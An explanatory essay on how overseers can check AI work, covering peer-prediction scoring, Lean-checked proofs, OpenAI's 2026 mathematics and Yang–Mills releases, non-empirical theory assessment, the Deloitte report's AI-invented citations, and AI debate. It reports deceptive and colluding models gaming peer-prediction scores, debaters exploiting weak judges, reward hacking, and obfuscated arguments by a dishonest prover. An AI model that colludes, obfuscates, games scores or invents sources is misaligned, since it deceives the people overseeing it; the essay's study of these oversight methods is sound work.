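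Most tests of the truth serum show how people respond to being told that honest answers will earn the most, since researchers usually don't explain the formula. In one study by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. When it was hypothetical, they said they would give 77%, but only 47% if they had been told that honesty paid. In a study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, a similar statement lowered support for a hypothetical donation from 81% to 66%, still far above the 40% who voted for a real one.

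These studies show that people believe the researchers. The studies hardly test the formula, which participants didn't know. The statement that honesty pays best may also be false, because this is guaranteed only if the other participants are honest and the assumptions hold. Lehmann concludes that there is still too little evidence to recommend any of these schemes for science, policy or business, largely because people can't respond to incentives they don't understand.

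A more modest use of crowd-based scores is to find good forecasters before their questions resolve. In a 2023 study, Pavel Atanasov, Karger and Philip Tetlock scored resolved forecasts against outcomes and unresolved ones against the crowd's combined forecast. Using both kinds of score identified skilled forecasters better than past accuracy alone, especially when few questions had resolved. This could help an overseer assess a new model with almost no track record. However, the crowd-based scores predicted later accuracy very well in one of the two datasets and hardly at all in the other. The forecasters also expected to be scored on outcomes, so the study doesn't show that crowd-based scores would keep them honest.

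### Agreement without information

The minimum wage example has the same weakness that Gao's workers found. If all the economists answer "few" whatever their data show, each gets a Brier score of 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when everyone is honest. No one gains by being the first to tell the truth, because an economist who switched to "many" would score 0.148. The economists can settle on "few" without talking to one another, because it is the answer everyone expects.

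Later designers responded by making honesty the best-paid equilibrium. In the self-resolving market, people who all repeat the same probability earn nothing, because the logarithm of one is zero. Another solution, by the computer scientist Yuqing Kong, uses many similar questions. Suppose two judges label a batch of answers "right" or "wrong". For each half of the batch, the overseer calculates

D = (both say right) × (both say wrong) − (only the first says right) × (only the second says right)

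and pays the first judge D₁ × D₂, the product for the two halves. If each half has four answers, and the judges agree that two are right and two are wrong, D is 4 and the payment is 16. A judge who labels everything "right" gets nothing, because then D is zero.

But two judges who both reverse every label also get 16. This is hard to avoid because no scheme that uses only the reports can distinguish a set of honest answers from the same set with every label switched. In practice, judges may find it easier to coordinate on honesty than on systematic lying.

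A mistake that everyone believes is harder to deal with. If a flawed but famous study convinces all fifty economists that the law would eliminate few jobs, they can answer honestly, agree, and collect the full reward. The schemes reward people for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true. Under reciprocal scoring, even an economist who spots the flaw does best by predicting the other team's mistaken answer. The surprisingly popular rule might still identify the right answer, but only if some of the panel know about the flaw.

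Copies of a language model make this worse. Two copies that give identical labels to a balanced batch earn 16 under Kong's scheme even if both are guessing. They agree because they have the same network, whereas the proof assumes that agreement comes from the truth. Using different models only partly solves the problem, since nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes in the tests described earlier.

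### Language models as participants

A fee doesn't motivate a language model, but its developers can use the score as a training signal to make high-scoring answers more likely. They can also use the scores only to rank models, though the proofs about honesty then no longer apply directly.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did both. In their method, a small model called the expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the average of

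ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

over all participants and experts. An answer scores well if reading it makes the other answers less surprising.

They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a judge with 7 billion parameters rate the answers directly. The questions came from exams, and the researchers used the known answers only to check the results.

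Small experts were often better than large ones at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem itself depends more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower score. But the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy on only 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

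They also checked whether models scored higher in the subjects where they were more accurate.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All subjects outside science and technology | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The method thus worked best in subjects where an overseer often has other ways to check an answer. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting beliefs differ less in science, which would fit the theory's requirement that the differences be small. If so, the method may do badly on economic policy, where starting beliefs differ widely. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness ranged from −0.16 to 0.19, depending on the expert. Comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label produces low correlations, as the researchers point out,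 but this can't explain the negative ones.

Collusion remains a problem. In one experiment with four participants, deceptive answers scored below honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but above them when two or three were. With a smaller expert, a deceptive participant could generally raise its score by switching to honest answers, even when most of the others were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future research.

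In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues used Kong's payment. One model answered questions and three others judged the answers, then adjusted their judgements over ten rounds to increase their payments. The table compares the judges' majority vote with the best of four other ways of choosing an answer.

| Test | Best alternative | With peer payments |
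|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on the middle two tests are large. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, which is higher than any of these methods scored. On the hardest questions, where an overseer would most need help, the payments made the judges agree more often but did not raise their accuracy above chance.

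Chen and colleagues argue that the judges' reports are independent given the truth because the models run separately. Running them separately rules out copying, but the judges could still share mistakes learned from the same training data. One judge was also the model that wrote the answers. The models in both studies are now old, though some that Qiu and colleagues ranked were large. Both studies checked accuracy only on questions with known answers, and neither tested an economic forecast, a policy estimate or a strategy.

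## Theoretical science: formal proof and the assessment of untested theories

Mathematics has no experiments, but checking a proof is more decisive than experimental evidence such as an X-ray pattern. If every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, the theorem is true wherever the axioms hold, however many experts doubt it. Physicists can check a derivation in the same way, but this won't show whether the theory they started from describes the world.

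### What Lean checks

For most of history, mathematicians checked proofs by reading them. A proof assistant is a program that checks them mechanically, and OpenAI uses one called Lean. For example, we can prove on paper that the square of an even number is even by writing the even number n as 2k, where k is a whole number. Then n² = 4k² = 2 × 2k², which is even. In Lean, the author writes the theorem in a formal language, with an exact definition of "even", and justifies each change from one expression to the next. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

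The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. A thousand bad attempts by a model do no harm as long as the kernel rejects them. Ding and colleagues call this the purest case of a discovery that people can trust because a verifier, not the model's own judgement, determines what counts.

An overseer still has a few things to check. Lean lets authors write the word "sorry" in place of a missing step. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, all with Lean proofs, Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry". But an author can get the same effect by adding the missing step as a new axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so an overseer can check for this in seconds. Duhem's difficulty is milder here than in physics, because all the assumptions are listed. The kernel may also have a bug. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026),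 a blog post on formal mathematics, mentions one that Lean's developers wrote up in August. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces that risk.

It is harder to check whether the formal theorem matches its title. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file defined "prime" as "odd", its author could prove the "conjecture" in a line, since any even n is 1 + (n − 1). That mistake would be obvious in a short file, but in a long one a faulty definition may lie beneath many layers of other definitions. Lean also has conventions that surprise newcomers. For whole numbers from zero upwards, it defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. The kernel accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement, and only someone who knows the subject can notice the error.

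### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

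Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by the OpenAI repository's own figure, about 42% of the main results had been checked in Lean. Xena Project counts about 45% of the papers as having some Lean code, but that code doesn't necessarily prove everything a paper claims.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

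None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. This is weak evidence that Lean works, because all three failed through the same error. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a random error would have occurred in that group more than half the time even if Lean made no difference.

An earlier test gives a better reason to worry about the unformalised papers. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof. The company conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. It thought at least five attempts were probably right, but experts had already found a mistake in another that it had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The October model is stronger. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told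 Scientific American that he expects most of its results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The instructions may have made such errors more likely. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, quotes a line telling the model it was meant to produce a full solution even if a problem was open. A model given that instruction is probably less likely to stop and report failure. Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof, but when a proof isn't written in Lean, a human reader has to find the error.

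The papers with Lean code need checking too. According to the Xena Project, AI-written Lean code is important evidence, but only after some tests, and in November nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the formalised manuscripts first.

### Whether anyone understands it, and whether it is new

A true theorem may still be useless to people. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, describes the traditional norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A person who prompts a model may be unable to do any of these. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior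 mathematician found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't make sense of the paper. But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better than others at citing earlier work.

Judging importance takes experts even longer. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts near his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal check.

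Lean can't check whether a result is new either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions, which the keeper of the problem list had missed. The older literature settled the matter, as it did for A-Lab's compounds.

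Formal proof is stronger than any panel of experts in one respect, though, because whether a proof holds doesn't depend on how strongly experts agree. On 26 October OpenAI released a claimed proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain computing problems have no fast solution, is false. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis. If the proof holds, nearly all the experts were wrong. Mathematicians who met at Harvard that month still recommended, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), that formal proof should supplement existing practice and that subject experts should guide the libraries of definitions. This seems right, because the kernel, the program that checks a formal proof, can't catch an error in a definition.

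### A million lines about Yang–Mills theory

OpenAI's October announcement also included a result on Yang–Mills theory, the set of equations that physicists use for electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. The theory's predictions agree with experiment extremely well, but nobody had proved that the equations define a consistent theory without approximations. That proof is the first part of a Millennium Problem. The second part, which OpenAI didn't claim, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

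A model wrote a proof of the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory in ordinary language by 9 September, and the Lean version was ready on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on the blog of Columbia mathematical physicist Peter Woit. OpenAI gave the material to five physicists led by David Gross. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean code ran to about a million lines and the written proof to 1,147 pages, which the five did "not claim to fully understand". They relied on the computer to check the logic. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes their task as checking that the definitions and problem statements were the standard ones.

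Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed, and concluded that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

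Woit thinks the stronger theorem still isn't the one announced. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless the author also proves further properties of the theory. A weak-existence proof shows that a series of ever finer approximations has at least one limit, but doesn't show much about what the limit is like. Woit says OpenAI has proved only this. But Jaffe sits on the committee that accepted the result, and Witten calls it a very important milestone. Both sides could accept every line of the Lean code and still disagree about what counts as "existence".

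A much shorter result from February 2026 was easier to check, and people could do so themselves because its formula fits on a page. Andrew Strominger and other physicists had worked out by hand how up to six gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, scatter in certain special conditions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model produced a proof. The physicists tested the formula against an established method that builds each case from smaller ones. They also tested it in the limit where one gluon has almost no energy, for which the answer was already known.

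### A consistent theory can be false

Each of these results concerns what follows from a set of equations. OpenAI's physics material also includes a theory called SU(5), which the company presented as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. In another post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. The committee had not finished assessing the theory in late November.

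Even a flawless proof would not settle whether a theory describes nature. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a unified theory based on SU(5), which many physicists admired. It predicted that protons decay, but in the 1980s experimenters watched thousands of tonnes of water and did not see decays at the predicted rate. By contrast, physicists had good experimental reasons to trust Yang–Mills theory for decades before anyone claimed to have proved that it exists. Witten expects the new proof to change little about how physicists work.

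### Dawid's three arguments

String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, and it includes gravity. Its most distinctive effects should appear near the Planck energy, far beyond the reach of any collider. Many physicists still have considerable confidence in it. In a 2013 book, the philosopher Richard Dawid tried to reconstruct their reasons as three arguments.

- **No alternatives.** Physicists have searched hard for another theory that does the same job and haven't found one.
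- **Unexpected explanatory connections.** A theory made to explain one thing turns out to explain another. Physicists developed string theory around 1970 to describe the strong nuclear force, and a few years later noticed that it contained a particle with the properties expected of the carrier of gravity.
- **Past success.** Earlier theories in the same tradition, which physicists trusted for similar reasons, later passed experimental tests. The Higgs particle, predicted in 1964 and found in 2012, is the favourite example.

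All three arguments are indirect evidence about the unknown number of different theories that could account for what physicists have observed so far. If there are very few, the one physicists have is more likely to be right. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid concedes that none of the arguments is significant by itself and relies on them to support one another. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) applies the arguments to the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast, and it also requires at least two of them together.

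### How much does a failed search prove?

Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved in 2015 that a failed search for alternatives does raise the probability of a theory. Let T mean that the theory will agree with all relevant experiments, and F that scientists have found no alternative. Let yᵢ be the probability that exactly i alternatives exist, tᵢ the probability of T in that case, and fᵢ the probability of F. Then

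P(T | F) = Σ tᵢ fᵢ yᵢ / Σ fᵢ yᵢ

They show that this is larger than P(T) under five assumptions:

1. The failed search bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives.
2. How hard the problem is doesn't depend on the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
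5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that scientists consider possible, the larger number makes both the failed search and the theory's success strictly less likely.

These assumptions are mild, but they require the number of alternatives to be finite, so the argument won't persuade a physicist who is sure that infinitely many exist. The theorem also shows only that the probability rises, and the rise may be tiny.

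Suppose there is a 20% chance that string theory has one undiscovered rival and an 80% chance that it has nineteen. If all the candidates are equally credible, string theory has a 50% chance of being right in the first case and 5% in the second, or 14% overall. Suppose also that finding any rival requires mathematics that nobody has invented. Physicists would then probably fail either way, say 90% of the time with one rival and 80% with nineteen. After a failed search, the probability that string theory is right rises from 14% to 14.9%.

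Failing to find rivals would be much stronger evidence if the search were better. If physicists had an independent 10% chance of finding each rival, they would miss any given rival 90% of the time but miss all nineteen only 13.5% of the time. Finding none would then raise the probability from 14% to 33%. The strength of the argument thus depends on how likely the search was to succeed, which physicists can't observe directly.

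If theories without known rivals have usually passed their tests, that record suggests rivals are often scarce. Suppose a physicist therefore raises the chance of there being only one rival from 20% to 60%. String theory's probability is then 32% before the search and 33% after the less capable search, so the record accounts for nearly all of the increase. Applying the record to string theory again requires the likeness premise, that quantum gravity resembles the earlier cases, although experiments are much further out of reach.

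### Ellis, Silk and Rovelli

George Ellis and Joe Silk criticized this approach in *Nature* in 2014. They accused Dawid of changing the standard for believing a theory, arguing that belief should increase when observations support the theory, not when theorists make discoveries about it. They added that mathematical conclusions need not apply to the real world, and that experiments have refuted many beautiful theories, including SU(5).

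The physicist Carlo Rovelli agreed that scientists constantly use such arguments to decide what to work on, but he objected to calling the result "confirmation". To most people the word means strong evidence that a theory is right, but philosophers who use probability apply it to anything that makes a theory more likely, however slightly. He warned that physicists can talk themselves into confidence this way, as many did when they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find supersymmetric particles, which it hasn't. Rovelli also helped to found loop quantum gravity, another approach to the problem, so he doesn't accept that string theory has no alternatives.

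Dawid replies that experiment remains the final test, and that his arguments also rest on observation, though not of the theory's own predictions. The past-success argument, for instance, uses experimental results about other theories. He counts as alternatives only theories that would unify gravity with all the other forces, which loop quantum gravity doesn't attempt. He also accepts that an increase in probability matters to science only if it is significant.

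That last concession answers much of Rovelli's complaint, but his point about wording still seems right. A rise from 14% to 14.9% is "confirmation" in the technical sense, and few people would guess from the word that the rise could be so small. Dawid's answer about alternatives is less convincing. A stricter definition of a rival theory leaves fewer rivals, and nature may not have unified the forces in the way the definition requires.

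*No alternative to proliferation* (2017), by the physicist Daniele Oriti, adds the practical objection that physicists have less reason to look for alternatives to a theory if they treat the lack of them as a success. Oriti accepts that unexpected connections can help support a theory, but he thinks they should be combined with the deliberate development of many rivals.

### When a machine proposes the theory and looks for its rivals

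All of these authors had human physicists in mind. Extending their arguments to machines requires inference, because there are no measurements yet.

A machine could strengthen the no-alternatives argument because it can search far more widely for rival theories. If a rival exists and each of a hundred independent attempts has a 2% chance of finding it, at least one succeeds 87% of the time. But copies of one model aren't independent. If, in 80% of cases, the rival depends on an idea the model can't produce, the search fails at least 80% of the time, even with a million copies. An overseer could estimate the failure rate by training a model only on texts from before a known theory appeared and seeing whether it finds that theory, provided that no later material has leaked into the training data.

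The overseer should also not rely on the model that proposed the theory to search for rivals to it. If that model's training rewarded theories that people accept, it would have an incentive to search poorly. Physicists can check a rival theory that a machine proposes by testing whether it reproduces the known data, but they have no comparable way to check a report that no rival exists. It would make sense to give the search to another developer's model, reward that model for every viable rival it finds, and log everything it tries.

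Unexpected connections are much weaker evidence for a theory when a model produced it. They impress physicists because nobody built the theory to produce them. A model has been trained on text about both phenomena, so it may have built the theory to connect them. It can also generate theories in bulk. If a false theory has a 1% chance of explaining something extra by luck, about ten out of a thousand false theories will do so, and the developer may publish only those ten. OpenAI disclosed roughly how many mathematical problems its model had attempted. Anyone judging a machine's physical theory would likewise need to know roughly how many theories it discarded.

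The past-success argument offers the least support, because machine-made theories have almost no track record. A developer could build one in fields such as the physics of materials, where an experiment may take only months, but would need the likeness premise to apply that record to quantum gravity. The human record may also depend heavily on experiment. While physicists were building the Standard Model, new measurements kept eliminating their mistaken ideas, and a machine working on the Planck scale would have no such measurements to correct it.

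## Checking an argument piece by piece, and adding up the evidence

A proof assistant can check a formal proof completely because every step follows the same rules. A policy report contains several kinds of steps. An overseer can check some in minutes, some only indirectly and some not at all, so it helps to break the report into its steps first.

### The parts of a policy report

Suppose the legislature asks its model for the full argument behind the estimate of 12,000 lost jobs, and the model writes a report that recommends against the $17 minimum wage. The argument might have these parts, with invented numbers.

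| Part | What the report says | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | In a published study, a 10% rise in the minimum wage cut employment among affected workers by 2.25% | Find the study and read it |
| Data | 400,000 people in the state earn less than $17 an hour | Look it up in the official wage survey |
| Calculation | Going from $15 to $17 is a rise of 13.3%, which cuts employment by 3%, or 12,000 jobs | Repeat the arithmetic |
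| Causal assumption | The higher wage caused the losses in the study, and would have the same effect here | Only indirectly |
| Value judgement | The lost jobs matter more than higher pay for the other 388,000 | Legislators have to decide |
| Conclusion | The state should not raise the wage | Depends on everything above |

A clerk can check the first three parts in an afternoon. Analysts have only indirect evidence for the causal assumption, such as the within-study comparisons that followed LaLonde's. If the true effect here were 1% instead of 2.25%, the law would eliminate about 5,300 jobs, and the report would still pass all three checks.

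No one can check the value judgement in this way. A legislator who accepts every number may still support the law because so many people would earn more. A phrase like "unacceptable losses" can obscure such a judgement, and taking the argument apart makes it explicit.

The whole argument is no more likely to hold than its least certain part. If the legislature gives the causal assumption a 50% chance, then confirming the citation, the data and the arithmetic can't raise the argument above 50%. (The recommendation could still be right for some other reason.)

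### The Deloitte report

Sometimes nobody properly does even the checks a clerk could do. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), written by the consulting firm Deloitte, examined the IT system behind penalties for jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025, and in August a welfare academic told a journalist that some of its references didn't exist.

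Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations list the first examples. The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. A few days later, the journalist found that the report also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

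In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. Staff had reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also missed the rest. Three days before the final report, one of its officials had sent Deloitte a list of footnote problems that covered broken links and page numbers but none of the invented works.

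The department later checked the references one by one, mostly recording whether each work exists and whether its author, title and date are right. Even this check was imperfect, since one article by the legal scholar Terry Carney is listed under the same title in two different journals and the department marked both entries as accurate.

A real reference can also fail to support the sentence it follows. The report cited another article by Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte had used it to justify principles for designing the IT system, while the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the title would satisfy anyone who checks only that the article exists.

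Deloitte corrected the references, said that this changed none of its findings or recommendations, and repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of the contract's value according to Greens (2025), a statement by two opposition senators. The findings may well be sound, since Deloitte had also examined the system's code and rules, but if they hold without the references, they did not depend on them. The department's list replaces the invented article on welfare and personal responsibility with a real one by Adams about how the Australian Information Commissioner's office is organised. *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* cites the academic Christopher Rudge, who noticed that several new references had replaced each false one. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

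Even if every reference had been real and relevant, readers wouldn't have known whether the recommendations for improving the system were good, because their effects depend on how officials and jobseekers respond. If 95% of sound reports and 80% of unsound ones pass a reference check, passing favours soundness by only about 1.2 to 1, while failing counts against it by 4 to 1. As with coherence checks, a pass will be even weaker evidence if developers train models to pass.

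### Debate between two systems

Legislators don't have time to examine every step of a long argument. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, which uses a second AI system to look for the faulty step.

1. One system gives an answer and splits its argument into parts.
2. The other attacks the part that seems weakest.
3. The first system splits that part into smaller ones, and the second attacks one of those.
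4. They continue until the disputed step is small enough for a judge to decide. Whoever is right about that step wins.

If every part splits into ten and the debate goes four levels deep, the argument has 10,000 small steps, but the judge rules on only one. Debate should favour the truth because an argument for a false conclusion must contain a false claim or a faulty inference, which an honest opponent can attack. Developers would train both systems to win, hoping that honest argument is the best way to win.

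In the minimum wage case, the second system might challenge the assumption that the study's effect carries over to this state. The first would then have to claim, among other things, that the study covered similar wage levels. The dispute might end with whether any place in the study had a minimum wage above $14, which the judge can look up. If none did, the judge knows that the study doesn't support the estimate, but still doesn't know how many jobs the law would eliminate.

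The method needs an argument whose conclusion follows strictly from its parts, an opponent able to find the false part, and a judge who gets the last step right.

### What the trials found

Most experiments use a simpler version, in which two systems argue for opposite answers over a few rounds and a judge chooses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier trials. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study found no consistent advantage over judges answering on their own when the debaters had no such hidden information.

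A policy debate is usually more like the 2024 case, because the judge can read the same studies as the debaters. The hard part is weighing them, often despite strong opinions. Two later trials tested people who started with a view, one on disputed claims and the other on unfamiliar science.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, with sources. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Each method had 448 sessions.

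Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in all. They used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The table shows the share of correct answers.

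| Trial and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both trials, but a single adviser didn't. The reason is clearest when the single adviser was wrong. In 140 such sessions, Rahman and colleagues had the adviser argue against a judge who had started with the right answer, and only 49% of the judges kept it. In a debate, an opponent points out the weaknesses in the adviser's argument, which gives such a judge a reason to keep the right answer.

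The gains are still modest. Carro's judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Rahman's judges were also overconfident. Their stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. On related questions on the same subject, accuracy in Carro's study rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but Carro and colleagues report a p-value of 1.0 for this rise, so it doesn't support their claim that the benefit transfers.

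Using a weaker AI model as the judge would be much cheaper, but the results are mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges didn't help significantly. When similar judges on a panel discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

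Developers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues cite two such studies from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematical questions, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) than ordinary training on an AI's ratings.

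All of these accuracy figures come from questions with an answer key, because the researchers couldn't have scored the judges without one. Scientists had checked even the claims about masks, which the public disputes, against journal articles. For a question with no agreed answer, researchers can measure only whether the procedure is fair. An earlier study by Carro and others, which used subjective questions, found that speaking second can be an advantage. Speaking at the same time removes that bias, but nobody can show that it makes the verdicts on such questions more accurate.

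### Flaws that nobody can locate

An honest debater may know that an answer is wrong and still lose. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, which have so many plausible steps that nobody can find the flaw.

Suppose a dishonest system presents an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false. Its opponent has worked out another way that the conclusion is wrong, but every step looks reasonable. If the opponent attacks a step at random, it has a 1% chance of hitting the false one. Otherwise the judge finds nothing wrong with the disputed step, and the false answer wins. A judge who refused to believe any long argument would reject the correct ones too. Large economic models are prone to this problem because a forecast can be absurd even when every equation behind it looks defensible.

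*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, splits the problem into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If it knows that one of the 100 steps is false but not which one, it can give each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover then has to pick one of these estimates and show that it is too high or that it is too low, which it can't reliably do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

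This creates a problem for honest provers. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to all hold. If each step has a 99% chance of holding, the conclusion has a 37% chance of being right, but at 99.9% per step it has a 90% chance. The result then depends on differences of less than one percentage point, which a judge can hardly settle. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the parts change slightly. According to the paper, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument without stability, but the protocol may fail to establish a true conclusion whose only known argument is unstable.

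That seems appropriate for a dangerous decision. But the guarantee is theoretical, and the trials above used simple debates that don't test it. Arguments for a fifteen-year business strategy or a new trade policy tend to have many uncertain steps, and many of these arguments may therefore be unstable.

### Why reviewers may miss a machine's errors

Besides checking the parts of a single argument, an overseer may have to combine the results of many studies, all done by machines. Bowkis and colleagues examine this problem in AI safety research, where agents might produce most of the studies and someone would have to turn the results into a single probability that the next system is safe. They expect such research to contain mistakes that are harder to notice than human ones, even if no agent is scheming.

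Their first reason is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent's papers contain ten kinds of mistake, and reviewers notice eight. Training on the reviewers' ratings removes those eight. The papers are now better, but reviewers will miss every mistake that remains, so a clean review is no longer much evidence that a paper is free of mistakes.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

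Errors are more likely to recur across machine-written studies, because the agents share training data, methods and often the same network. Agents also write much faster than people can read, so reviewers under pressure will check each study less carefully. In a larger collection, studies can also depend on one another in more ways that go unnoticed. An agent may invent a flawed measure of success that hundreds of later studies adopt.

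Finally, some arguments may be beyond human understanding. The five physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills proof didn't fully understand it, but they could rely on Lean to check the logic. Nobody has a comparable program for checking arguments about whether an AI system is safe or whether a law will reduce employment.

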